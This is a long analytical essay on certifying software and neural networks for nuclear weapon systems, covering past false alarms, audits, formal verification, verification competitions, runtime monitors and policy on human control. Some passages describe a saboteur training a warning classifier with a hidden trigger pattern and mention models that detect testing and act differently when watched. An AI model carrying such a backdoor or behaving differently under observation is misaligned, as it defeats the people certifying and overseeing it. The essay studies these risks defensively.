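Even with realistic tests, somebody has to decide which answers count as correct. On 5 October 1960, an American radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. According to Borning, the warning system gave a certainty of 99.9%. The radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave.

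Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, used this case to explain what engineers can and cannot prove. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that programmers work from a simplified model of the world and write both the specification and the program in terms of it. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification, but not that the model agrees with the world, and the model used in 1960 left out the moon. Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency" than correctness.

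Smith gives an example of a program that meets its specification without doing what the programmer wanted. The program is meant to split a number into two factors, but the specification requires only two numbers whose product is the input. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then changes the specification to forbid 1 as an answer, and the new program meets it by returning −1 and −14.

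Simulations do not solve this, because engineers build them from the same kind of model. If nobody thinks of the moon when writing the specification, the simulator will probably omit it too.

The same thing can happen between parts of a system that each work as intended. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a Navy pilot ferrying missiles who, as instructed, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and because an antenna stood in the dummy's path, it fired a live one. Nothing on the aircraft had broken. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson goes further, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

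Smith admits that people also reason from incomplete models, so the argument does not imply that officers should replace every computer. But people can use information that the designers left out. In 1960, for example, it helped that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, where he was unlikely to be during a Soviet attack on the United States. The gap between model and world is also much smaller for some programs. Code that passes on a prearm message must handle only a short list of possible messages, while warning software must handle anything that might appear in the sky.

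### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a Soviet missile attack. Borning writes that someone had loaded a tape of simulated attack data into a computer mistakenly left connected to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. According to the National Security Archive, a telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to call President Carter when the warning proved false.

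In Smith's slightly different account, the tape was on a spare computer, which went into service automatically when the main one developed a problem. NORAD (1980) needed four months of testing and analysis to establish the cause.

The next alarms came from filler messages that NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to test the communications links. These messages had the same format as attack messages, with a zero for the number of missiles, and they included no error-detecting code. When a chip in the communications computer failed, the computer began replacing the zero with random digits.

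Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber command's headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later showed more. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. Duty officers quickly became suspicious because NORAD saw no attack, different command posts had different numbers, and the numbers followed no logical pattern. By Borning's account, they cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

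The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary to the president, traces three false warnings to the same component. The first, on 28 May, lasted only six seconds. After the second, on 3 June, engineers changed the program so it would recognise a repeat. The fault returned on 6 June, and the new code did not immediately identify it.

More test runs of the program would probably not have prevented any of these alarms. In 1979 the software displayed the data it received, and the mistake was giving it the wrong data. In 1980 a standard error check would have caught most of the corrupted messages, and a reviewer reading the message format could have noticed that the check was missing. Rules like the Air Force's current ones, which protect critical signals against flipped bits, address faults like the one in 1980. The alarms therefore support careful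 design and review as much as they support the sceptics' case.

The alarms are also evidence that governments can accept software despite warnings. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, had warned the Air Force of serious problems in NORAD's new computer system, but the Air Force accepted it in September 1979, two months before the first alarm. GAO later expected changes to message formats and error checking to prevent a repeat of the June alarms, but its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that false events had not stopped.

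Borning did not think the United States had come close to launching its missiles. Officers had time to notice that something was wrong, and NORAD's procedures required confirmation from independent sensors. Borning worried more about the same fault during a crisis, when officers would be less willing to blame a computer and the Soviet Union might respond to the American alert with one of its own. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time, was more worried than Borning about false alerts in peacetime. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* quotes his remark that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and his concern about complacency in handling them.

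### What auditors and testers have found since

The trial calculation assumes that failures occur at random, which is a poor assumption for cyberattacks. If one input in four billion makes a program misbehave, random testing will probably take a long time to find it, but an attacker who knows that input can send it on the first attempt. A low measured failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the software is secure.

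In 2018 GAO reported that testers had used fairly simple tools to take control of new American weapon systems, helped by poor password management and unencrypted communications. According to Borja, GAO did not name the systems in the audit but confirmed that they included nuclear ones. Borja also cites the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found in 2013 that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of the nuclear arsenal. In 2017 the board was still calling for a programme to certify nuclear forces and their command systems against cyberattack.

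A later GAO report, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), examined the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. The agency had adopted most of the basic risk-management practices for computers inside its weapons or in contact with them, but it had no strategy for cyber threats specific to those computers.

When the Pentagon tested new terminals for sending nuclear orders by satellite in 2015, some emergency messages arrived corrupted or not at all. The testers also criticised the programme's models for predicting how many faults remained. Records released in 2016 showed that nobody had completed a vulnerability assessment of the infrared warning satellites, or a penetration test, in which friendly hackers try to break in.

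In the most revealing case in Borja's analysis, which involved no attacker, five launch control centres at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for a little under an hour on 23 October 2010. One analysis traced the fault to a badly seated circuit card in a single centre. The card jammed a communications channel that all five centres took turns using, so having five centres offered no protection. During the outage, the centres also could not send the signals that normally stop the missiles from obeying a launch command from an aircraft. The Air Force had never made some of the changes that investigators recommended after similar faults in 1998.

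The evidence shows that the government had deployed or was buying systems without having done checks that were well within its power. More realistic testing would have helped with some of these problems, whatever its limits in demonstrating failure rates as low as one in a billion. The evidence does not show that a hacker could launch a Minuteman. Borja says that no single weakness identified in the analysis would let an attacker retarget a missile and fire it, and most of the evidence concerns faults and missing inspections, not successful attacks on nuclear systems.

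### How much of the burden hardware can carry

Defenders of the existing approach reply that software does not have to achieve a failure probability of one in a billion on its own. Leveson attributes the record on accidental detonation to simple mechanical systems and the decision to keep software out of the part of the design that prevents it.

Suppose that the limit is one in a billion and that a mechanical barrier stops all but one in a million of the faulty signals that reach it. The software then needs a failure probability of only one in a thousand. Showing that takes 4,600 trials without a failure, or 77 minutes at one trial a second. Weapons containing software can therefore meet the American criteria without the new methods of design and testing that Epifanovskaya says they need, provided that the software cannot defeat the barrier.

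Launch is harder, because the barriers have to open when the correct commands arrive. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* gives a more optimistic analysis, describing the steps at a missile site as "fairly robust" against cyberattack. People carry out the procedures, which rarely change, and much of the checking is physical. It raises more concern about the communications that carry the order and the systems that combine information for the president. A false warning could lead to a launch without defeating a mechanical switch if it convinced people who may have only minutes to decide. A second sensor helps only if the software that merges the data from both is sound.

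### Proving a program correct

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range, so there is no need to count trials for that property. Parnas did not expect it to help, because the programs he had seen proved were well under 500 lines long and he distrusted long proofs that only their author would read. *Computing for SDI* (1985), an unpublished draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs.

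Researchers have since verified programs much longer than 500 lines. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that about 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The code is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. The Air Force's rules require this kind of separation between critical and ordinary software. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines. A computer checked every step, which largely answers Parnas's worry about unread proofs.

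Compilers can contain errors too, and rebuilding a weapon program with the same faulty compiler will reproduce the same errors. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports tests of CompCert and several other C compilers using randomly generated programs. The tests found wrong translations in all the others but none in the parts of CompCert covered by the proof.

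Epifanovskaya wants formal methods used for all the software in nuclear weapons, starting at the design stage. That would be realistic for small programs that handle critical signals, and these programs already have to be simple enough to read. It would be much harder for warning software, partly because it is large and partly because nobody can write down everything a sensor might detect.

Cost has been the main obstacle to proving small programs correct, and AI may remove much of that cost. AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs in mathematics. If they can do the same for weapon code, engineers could redo a proof after each update without months of work. The AI need not be trustworthy, because a small, separate program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step.

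People would still have to read the specification, because a proof of the wrong statement is of little use, however easy it is to produce. An AI asked to prove that Smith's factoring program meets its specification would succeed, but the program would still return 1 and 14. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the machine. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor and memory work properly, so it would not cover a chip that inserts random digits. A proof of the 1979 warning software would not have stopped anyone from loading the wrong tape.

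For the same reason, a proof does not supply the missing probability. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that their specification is complete and their assumptions hold. There is still a one-in-a-thousand chance that the proof does not apply to the weapon they built, and they would need other evidence to show that the weapon was safe in that case.

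## Whether a neural network can be certified at all

The surety engineers want code that people can read, and the sceptics of testing want mathematical proof. A neural network meets the first demand poorly and the second only in part. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. No engineer chooses the individual weights, and a single weight rarely means anything to a reader. But a trained network is still a mathematical function, so engineers can prove some things about it.

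### The Air Force's rules applied to a frozen network

The easiest case is a frozen classifier, whose weights stay fixed after training, such as one that labels infrared images "launch" or "no launch". The Air Force's software manual does not cover attack warning, but no other public rulebook has such a detailed test. The Department of the Air Force counts parameters and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates, so the rules would cover the weights as well as the program that runs the classifier.

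A frozen classifier can satisfy several of these rules. Its program can be ordinary C with a fixed memory layout and the weights in read-only memory, so it cannot modify itself. It usually performs the same number of multiplications for every image, which makes its worst-case running time easier to calculate than that of many handwritten programs.

Making a neural network deterministic takes some care, because computers round fractions and the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The graphics processors that run most networks may add numbers in a different order each time. If the processor always uses the same order, the network will give the same answer to the same image.

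Checkers can also compare the weights in the weapon with the certified weights, bit for bit, but this is less useful than it is for ordinary code. Checkers can recompile a program to show that the executable came from source code they have read. The nearest equivalent for a network is to repeat the training with the same data, random numbers and order of steps. Even if the retrained weights matched exactly, someone would still have to search the training data for sabotage. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that attackers can manipulate training data so that a system learns the wrong thing.

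The rules that depend on understanding the code are the hardest for a neural network to meet. The code that does the network's multiplication and addition easily meets the manual's readability rule, but the weights do not. Developers must also trace every safety requirement down to the lowest unit of software, usually a function. In ordinary code, the requirement to reject a damaged message traces to the function that checks messages. In a network, every requirement, including the one not to mistake the moon for a missile, traces to the same function that multiplies and adds, so developers could complete the paperwork without explaining how the network meets any of them.

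Test coverage has the same weakness. The manual's preferred way to find unused code is to run tests that together execute every statement in the program. Classifying a single image can execute almost every statement in a simple classifier, so the developer could report nearly full coverage after one test.

Sabotage is probably the hardest problem, because the strictest check, the NSCCA, has to rule out hidden functions. A saboteur could train the classifier to output "no launch" whenever a small pattern appears in one corner of the image. That behaviour could be spread over thousands of weights, leaving no suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find. The readability rule uses "should", which leaves the Safety Center some discretion, but the requirements on tracing and sabotage use "shall", so a frozen network would probably need a formal deviation.

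### Models that keep learning, and language models

A model that keeps learning in service loses its certification at the first update, because the new weights make it a new, uncertified configuration. Engineers could let a copy learn on a separate computer and submit each updated version for certification, but each version they certified would be a frozen model.

A large language model can be frozen too. It normally chooses its words partly at random, but engineers can turn that off. It is still hard to certify, mainly because of its size and purpose. It accepts any text, and nobody can write a complete specification of good advice in a nuclear crisis. Some recent models also show signs of detecting that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the general danger that a system will behave differently under observation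 to malware that stays inactive in a test environment.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to operate without human control in nuclear operations. They contrasted it with rule-based automation, which nuclear forces had used for decades. They warned that attackers could poison training data or design inputs to fool a network, and they knew of no solution to the second problem. Researchers can now prove that some networks resist such inputs when the changes are small.

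### A proof about two neurons

Formal verification replaces reading the weights with calculating what they can do. Suppose a toy network receives one number, x, for the brightness of a hot spot. It raises an alarm if its output, y, is above 2.5. Sunlight reflected from clouds can produce any brightness from 0 to 4, and the engineers want to prove that it never sets off the alarm. The network has two neurons:

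h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The rule max(0, …), known as ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Testing brightnesses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives outputs of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1. All five outputs are below 2.5, but the tests leave out every brightness between the tested values.

A verification tool can start by working out the range of each neuron. When x is between 0 and 4, h₁ is between 0 and 3, and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The output would be highest if h₁ were 3 and h₂ were 0, so y cannot exceed 3. This bound holds for every brightness, but it is too high to show that y stays below the alarm level. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 3 only when x is 4, and h₂ is then 1, not 0.

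The tool can then split the problem according to which neurons are on, meaning above zero:

| h₁ | h₂ | Brightness | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 to 3 | x − 1 | 2 |
| On | On | 3 to 4 | 5 − x | 2 |
| Off | On | Impossible | None | None |

In each row the output follows a straight line, so its highest value is at one end of the range. The output never exceeds 2, which proves that reflected sunlight in this range cannot set off the alarm. If the alarm level were 1.5, the same calculation would produce a counterexample, such as a brightness of 3.

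Each extra neuron can double the number of combinations, so 300 neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore start with bounds that take little computation and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

### From collision avoidance to larger networks

The best-known early test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Katz and colleagues studied in *Reluplex* (2017). The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the encounter and five possible advisories. One property they checked was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

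Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

ACAS Xu suits formal verification unusually well. Its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can describe a dangerous encounter as a set of ranges. The networks also replaced a large table of precomputed advice, so engineers could compare their outputs with the table.

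The 2026 competition covered a much wider range of networks:

| Task | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a small drone | 275 | The controller is stable within a set region |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 per network | The advice meets safety rules for specified encounters |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Predictions respond sensibly to changed sensor readings |
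| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value |
| Classifying images with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all |

Transformers are the type of network behind large language models. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 90,000 times larger.

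Research on neural network verification is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks. Its best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (94%), proving 1,982 properties true and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

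A typical problem concerns one image or one range of inputs, and the VGGNet-16 benchmark contains 18 problems. The 94% figure is therefore not the share of networks that the tool certified.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5% of them right. A tool could prove for only 66% of the photographs that the answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These are strong results for the field, but they are far from the failure rates that nuclear engineers discuss.

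The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the regular track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers want every claim that a property holds to eventually come with a proof that a separate program could check.

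Rounding leaves another gap, because many tools assume exact arithmetic but processors round numbers. If a network's output is very close to the alarm level, a property proved with exact arithmetic could fail on the chip. The organisers fixed the software versions and the type of hardware so that borderline results would be reproducible, but they acknowledge that results might differ on other systems. A proof for a weapon would have to cover the arithmetic of its actual processor.

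### Why the general problem is hard, and what changed in October 2026

No known method is fast on every network, because verification is NP-complete. An engineer can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network once, but finding one can take far longer. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) splits the search into guessing which neurons are on and then solving a linear program. Computers can solve the linear program quickly, but the search can be slow because there are so many possible guesses.

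The other half of the argument shows that verifying some networks amounts to solving hard puzzles. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the task is to determine whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". One competition benchmark turns these puzzles into networks. A puzzle with 100 choices and 500 conditions becomes a network with 700 hidden neurons, and finding an input that produces a particular output solves the puzzle. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even with only four neurons in each layer.

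Many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose exponents grow more slowly than n. Any argument that relied on this hypothesis to show that verification must take exponential time has lost its support.

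NP-completeness does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and nobody has found a fast method for every NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker hypothesis is still plausible. If true, it would rule out an algorithm that takes time proportional to 2^(n^0.99), for example, so very large problems would still be out of reach.

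The new algorithms also make no practical difference for inputs of any size engineers could use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search whenever the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

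The improvement does not automatically extend to verification either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the improvement carries over to a problem if a suitable translation into 3-SAT exists, but that a translation with too many extra variables can lose the benefit. Translating a network would probably require variables for each step of its arithmetic, not just for each neuron.

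The general problem may be harder still on real hardware, which rounds numbers. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verification is PSPACE-hard for some networks that use rounded numbers, and researchers believe PSPACE includes problems harder than any in NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* adds that a small network whose output feeds back into its input can carry out any computation, so no method can always predict what such a network will eventually do. A language model works in a similar loop, but the result does not strictly apply because the model's memory is limited.

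All these results concern the worst case. Engineers can design a network to be easy to verify, and they can reject one if the tool runs out of time. NP-completeness therefore does not prevent them from certifying a particular small network.

### A stable answer can still be wrong

Most of the image benchmarks test robustness, which means that small changes to a known input do not change the label. If the original image has values x₁, x₂ and so on, the tool tries to prove that the label stays the same for every image x′ in which

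|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

ε is the largest change allowed to each value. The formula does not cover whether the original label was correct, so people have to establish that separately. If somebody labelled an image of a missile launch as a cloud, a robust network may repeat the mistake for every similar image.

The two-neuron network could fail in the same way. Suppose a new missile burns with a brightness of 3. The network outputs 2 and no alarm sounds. The proof that clouds never set off the alarm is still valid, and it also proves that the network will always miss this missile.

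Robustness proofs also cover very little of what a sensor might see. The small photographs in the competition have 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. A change of up to two levels leaves at most five possibilities for each value, so proofs around 10,000 photographs would cover less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images. Nearly all the remaining images are meaningless noise, but they include almost every scene missing from the test set. A network trained without examples of the rising moon could be provably robust around every training image and still repeat the false alarm of 1960.

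Engineers would prefer to prove a statement about the world, such as "the network detects every missile of this type in clear weather". That requires a mathematical description of every image such a missile could produce. One competition benchmark partly addresses this by joining two networks. The first generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. A verification tool can then check whether the two distances agree over a whole range of distances. But the result covers only pictures that the first network can generate, so the specification depends on a learned component too.

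### No real attacks to learn from

Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a neural network for missile warning would have to learn from test flights, space launches, conventional missile strikes and simulations. It could learn from these what a rocket plume looks like, but they are a poor guide to how hundreds of missiles launched together would look to sensors that the attacker was jamming or damaging.

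Having few real examples also limits what engineers can claim. Suppose they keep 50 recorded launches out of the training data and the network detects all of them. By the calculation for clean trials, they can be 99% confident only that it misses fewer than about 9% of such launches, and even this assumes that future launches will resemble those 50. Testing on millions of simulated launches could give a much lower figure, but it would mostly measure how well the network had learned the simulator.

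The Air Force's manual requires evaluators to use data that accurately represent operational use. Maintenance software can meet this rule because a missile force produces maintenance records every day, but it is unclear whether a network that warns of a mass attack can.

Even with good early data, a model can fail when conditions change. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn of brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions of training. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They also explain that testing can cause the problem. If developers keep adjusting a model until it does well in Europe, it may get worse in the tropics, even though the original training data included both.

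A missile-warning network could lose accuracy if its input data changed because of an ageing sensor, a new satellite or a new rocket fuel. An adversary could also cause such a change deliberately, by choosing a trajectory or decoy that was not in the network's training data. A certificate for a frozen network would therefore need an expiry date, or at least a list of changes that would void it. Retraining would restore the network's accuracy, but the retrained network would have to be certified again.

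### Aviation guidance and interpretability

Civil aviation has the most developed alternative to reading the weights. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning, built around a process called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. They keep separate data for the final tests and document the training. They verify the trained model, then verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance is for models that are frozen before approval.

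This does for the training process what the Air Force's rules do for handwritten code. Formal verification can support it, and in 2023 EASA and the aerospace company Collins published a joint report explaining how. Collins also supplied the competition's networks for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of the properties require a prediction to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within certain limits.

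Learning assurance could support the claim that a network performs at a measured rate under stated conditions. This approach would suit an AI tool for missile maintenance, where engineers can compare each prediction with the part they later remove. It would be much less suitable for attack warning, because developers cannot show that their data cover the conditions that matter most. Learning assurance also gives limited protection against a saboteur on the development team, who might corrupt both the data and the records.

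Interpretability research tries to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal calculations. It is currently more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a network has none. For example, researchers might discover that a launch detector relies on a time stamp in the corner of its training images, which would be an excellent reason to reject it. But if they found no fault, they might have missed one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, conclude that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that AI experts would universally accept as conclusive.

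### A simple monitor that can overrule the network

Engineers can also leave the network uncertified and certify a small program that limits what it can do. Suppose a cruise missile carries a conventional inertial navigator, which estimates its position from its own motion, and a network that estimates it by matching camera images to a map. Engineers have shown that the inertial estimate is never more than 1 km wrong. A monitor accepts the network's estimate only if it is within 1 km of the inertial one, and otherwise uses the inertial estimate. If N is the network's estimate, I the inertial estimate and T the true position, then whenever the monitor accepts N:

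|N − T| ≤ |N − I| + |I − T| ≤ 1 km + 1 km = 2 km

The monitor keeps the missile's position estimate from ever being more than 2 km wrong, even if a saboteur trained the network. Checkers can confirm this without understanding the network's weights, because the monitor is a few lines of ordinary code that they can read and prove correct. It must compare the network's output with an inertial track that the network has never corrected. Otherwise, a series of small, acceptable corrections could lead the missile anywhere.

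The guarantee is looser than the 1 km guaranteed with the inertial navigator alone. The network may make the missile more accurate on most flights, but the certificate would have to state the worst case.

The Air Force's manual already contains similar ideas, such as the small "keep alive" device. The manual also exempts a navigation component from the NSATE if its information can only block a launch or release and the system does not also use that information to validate the target location. A neural network confined to that role could not launch a weapon, though it could stop one from working when it should. Designers would also have to keep the network from blocking a safing command.

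A monitor needs a condition that simple code can check and a safe action to take when the condition fails. Navigation can provide both, but attack warning provides neither in full, because no short program can determine whether an attack is real, and the network would be unnecessary if one could. A monitor could still require radar to confirm an infrared detection before the system issues an alert. That would make it harder for a faulty network to cause a false alarm on its own, but it would not help if the network missed a real launch.

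Designers can choose which of these errors the network is able to cause. If the existing warning software keeps running unchanged and the network may only add possible launches to the display, the network can raise false alarms but cannot remove a real attack from the screen. A network that may only dismiss detections cannot invent an attack, but it can hide one. In both designs, certified code can prevent one kind of error, and the officers reading the display have to catch the other.

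## The case for allowing AI under national limits and human approval

A state can use a neural network for a modest job without first settling whether every neural network could pass certification. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) argues that governments should judge AI one use at a time, set their own limits and keep people in charge of the launch decision. Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, treats machine learning as another way of programming a computer, so it could be used anywhere the nuclear enterprise already uses computers. The possible uses range from the launch decision, where Lin considers AI absurd, to a word processor that finishes an officer's sentences, which nobody objects to. Most serious proposals lie in between.

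### Lin's six conditions

Lin lists six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI less risky:

1. Mistakes would cost little.
2. Companies are pursuing something similar, so the military can borrow their experience.
3. People have time to review the output.
4. Somebody can compare the output with a clear right answer.
5. The rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails.
6. An independent safeguard can catch the worst failures and limit the damage.

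The conditions have no common scale, so Lin suggests looking at how many of them a proposal meets. Lin does not score particular uses against all six, but a rough scoring might look like this:

| Use | Cheap mistakes | Commercial equivalent | Time to review | Clear right answer | Separable | Independent safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when missile parts will fail | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
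| Planning cruise missile routes in peacetime | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Merging warning data during a possible attack | No | Partly | Very little | Only afterwards | Depends on the design | Partly |
| Recommending a response in a crisis | No | No | Very little | No | Depends on the design | Partly |

It would be a mistake to judge a use by how many conditions it meets, because the first condition matters far more than the second. Lin illustrates the sixth with an AI system that launches missiles but includes a way to disable any it launches by accident. The system is safer with this safeguard, but Lin adds that this does not make it acceptable. Some uses have to stay off limits however many of the other conditions they meet. Even maintenance can fail the first condition, because a wrong prediction about a warhead's safety switch could be much worse than the nuisance of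 a wrong prediction about a pump.

People who favour human approval also disagree about crisis advice, which does badly in the table. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that American planners should use models to predict how China would respond to a strike. In Peters's hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base, and a model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people do.

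Finding out whether they do is difficult. To rule out a 10% chance of a strike on Hawaii with 99% confidence, planners would need to see 44 comparable crises pass without one, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. There have been no comparable crises. Lin's fourth condition is meant for this kind of case, and Lin specifically warns against using AI to judge intent.

### Where AI could improve surety

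Lin expects AI to help most directly with controlling who gets near the weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program certifies people for nuclear duties and continuously evaluates them on matters such as debt, drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of computers. These evaluations produce more information than officials can easily read as it arrives. An AI tool could flag worrying items for a person to review.

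Suppose 10,000 people hold certification and ten of them have become unreliable. A model that catches 90% of the unreliable people and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce nine correct flags and about 100 false ones. Reading about 109 files closely is much easier than reading 10,000, which is a good argument for the tool. But about eleven in twelve flags would be wrong, so reviewers might get used to dismissing them, and the model would still miss one of the ten unreliable people.

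AI could also help to identify people at entrances, for example by the way they walk. If gait recognition were required in addition to badges, codes and guards, a software error alone could not let in an intruder. But it could keep out a crew member with a sprained ankle, so a base would need another way to admit people whom the software wrongly rejected.

AI might also improve missile warning. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Another use would be to look for unusual sensor readings that suggest an equipment fault. This second use seems safer if the tool only warns officers about a suspicious sensor and leaves the detection on the screen.

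### Why Lin prefers national limits to treaties

Satellites can detect a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but not what a computer is doing. Lin argues that on-site inspectors would do little better, because they would need to view the code actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that an agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that governments should not rely on one. Limits that a government places on its own forces avoid this problem because they do not require foreign inspection.

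National limits work only against dangers that a state creates for itself, such as a faulty warning model. If a rival used AI to find American missile submarines, no American rule would help, and the United States might fear a first strike that could destroy its ability to retaliate. Lin accepts that national limits do not remove this danger.

A limit that covers only nuclear systems can also miss nuclear risks from AI in conventional systems. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner might see the attack as the start of a nuclear war, even though no nuclear command system used AI.

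How much AI a state can safely accept also depends on where it bases its weapons. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which gives leaders a reason to launch them on warning, before the attack lands. A false warning is therefore more dangerous for a state with silo-based missiles than for one that keeps its weapons on submarines, and a warning model that could be tolerable for the submarine force could be reckless for the silo force. Lin takes no position on scrapping the silos.

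### What American policy and law require

The United States has made several promises about human control that differ in scope. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects most of the official wording. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the text of the 2024 law under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

| Date | Document | Where a person must be involved |
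|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear posture review | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| December 2024 | Defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| February 2026 | Pentagon statement to *The Washington Post* | Decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

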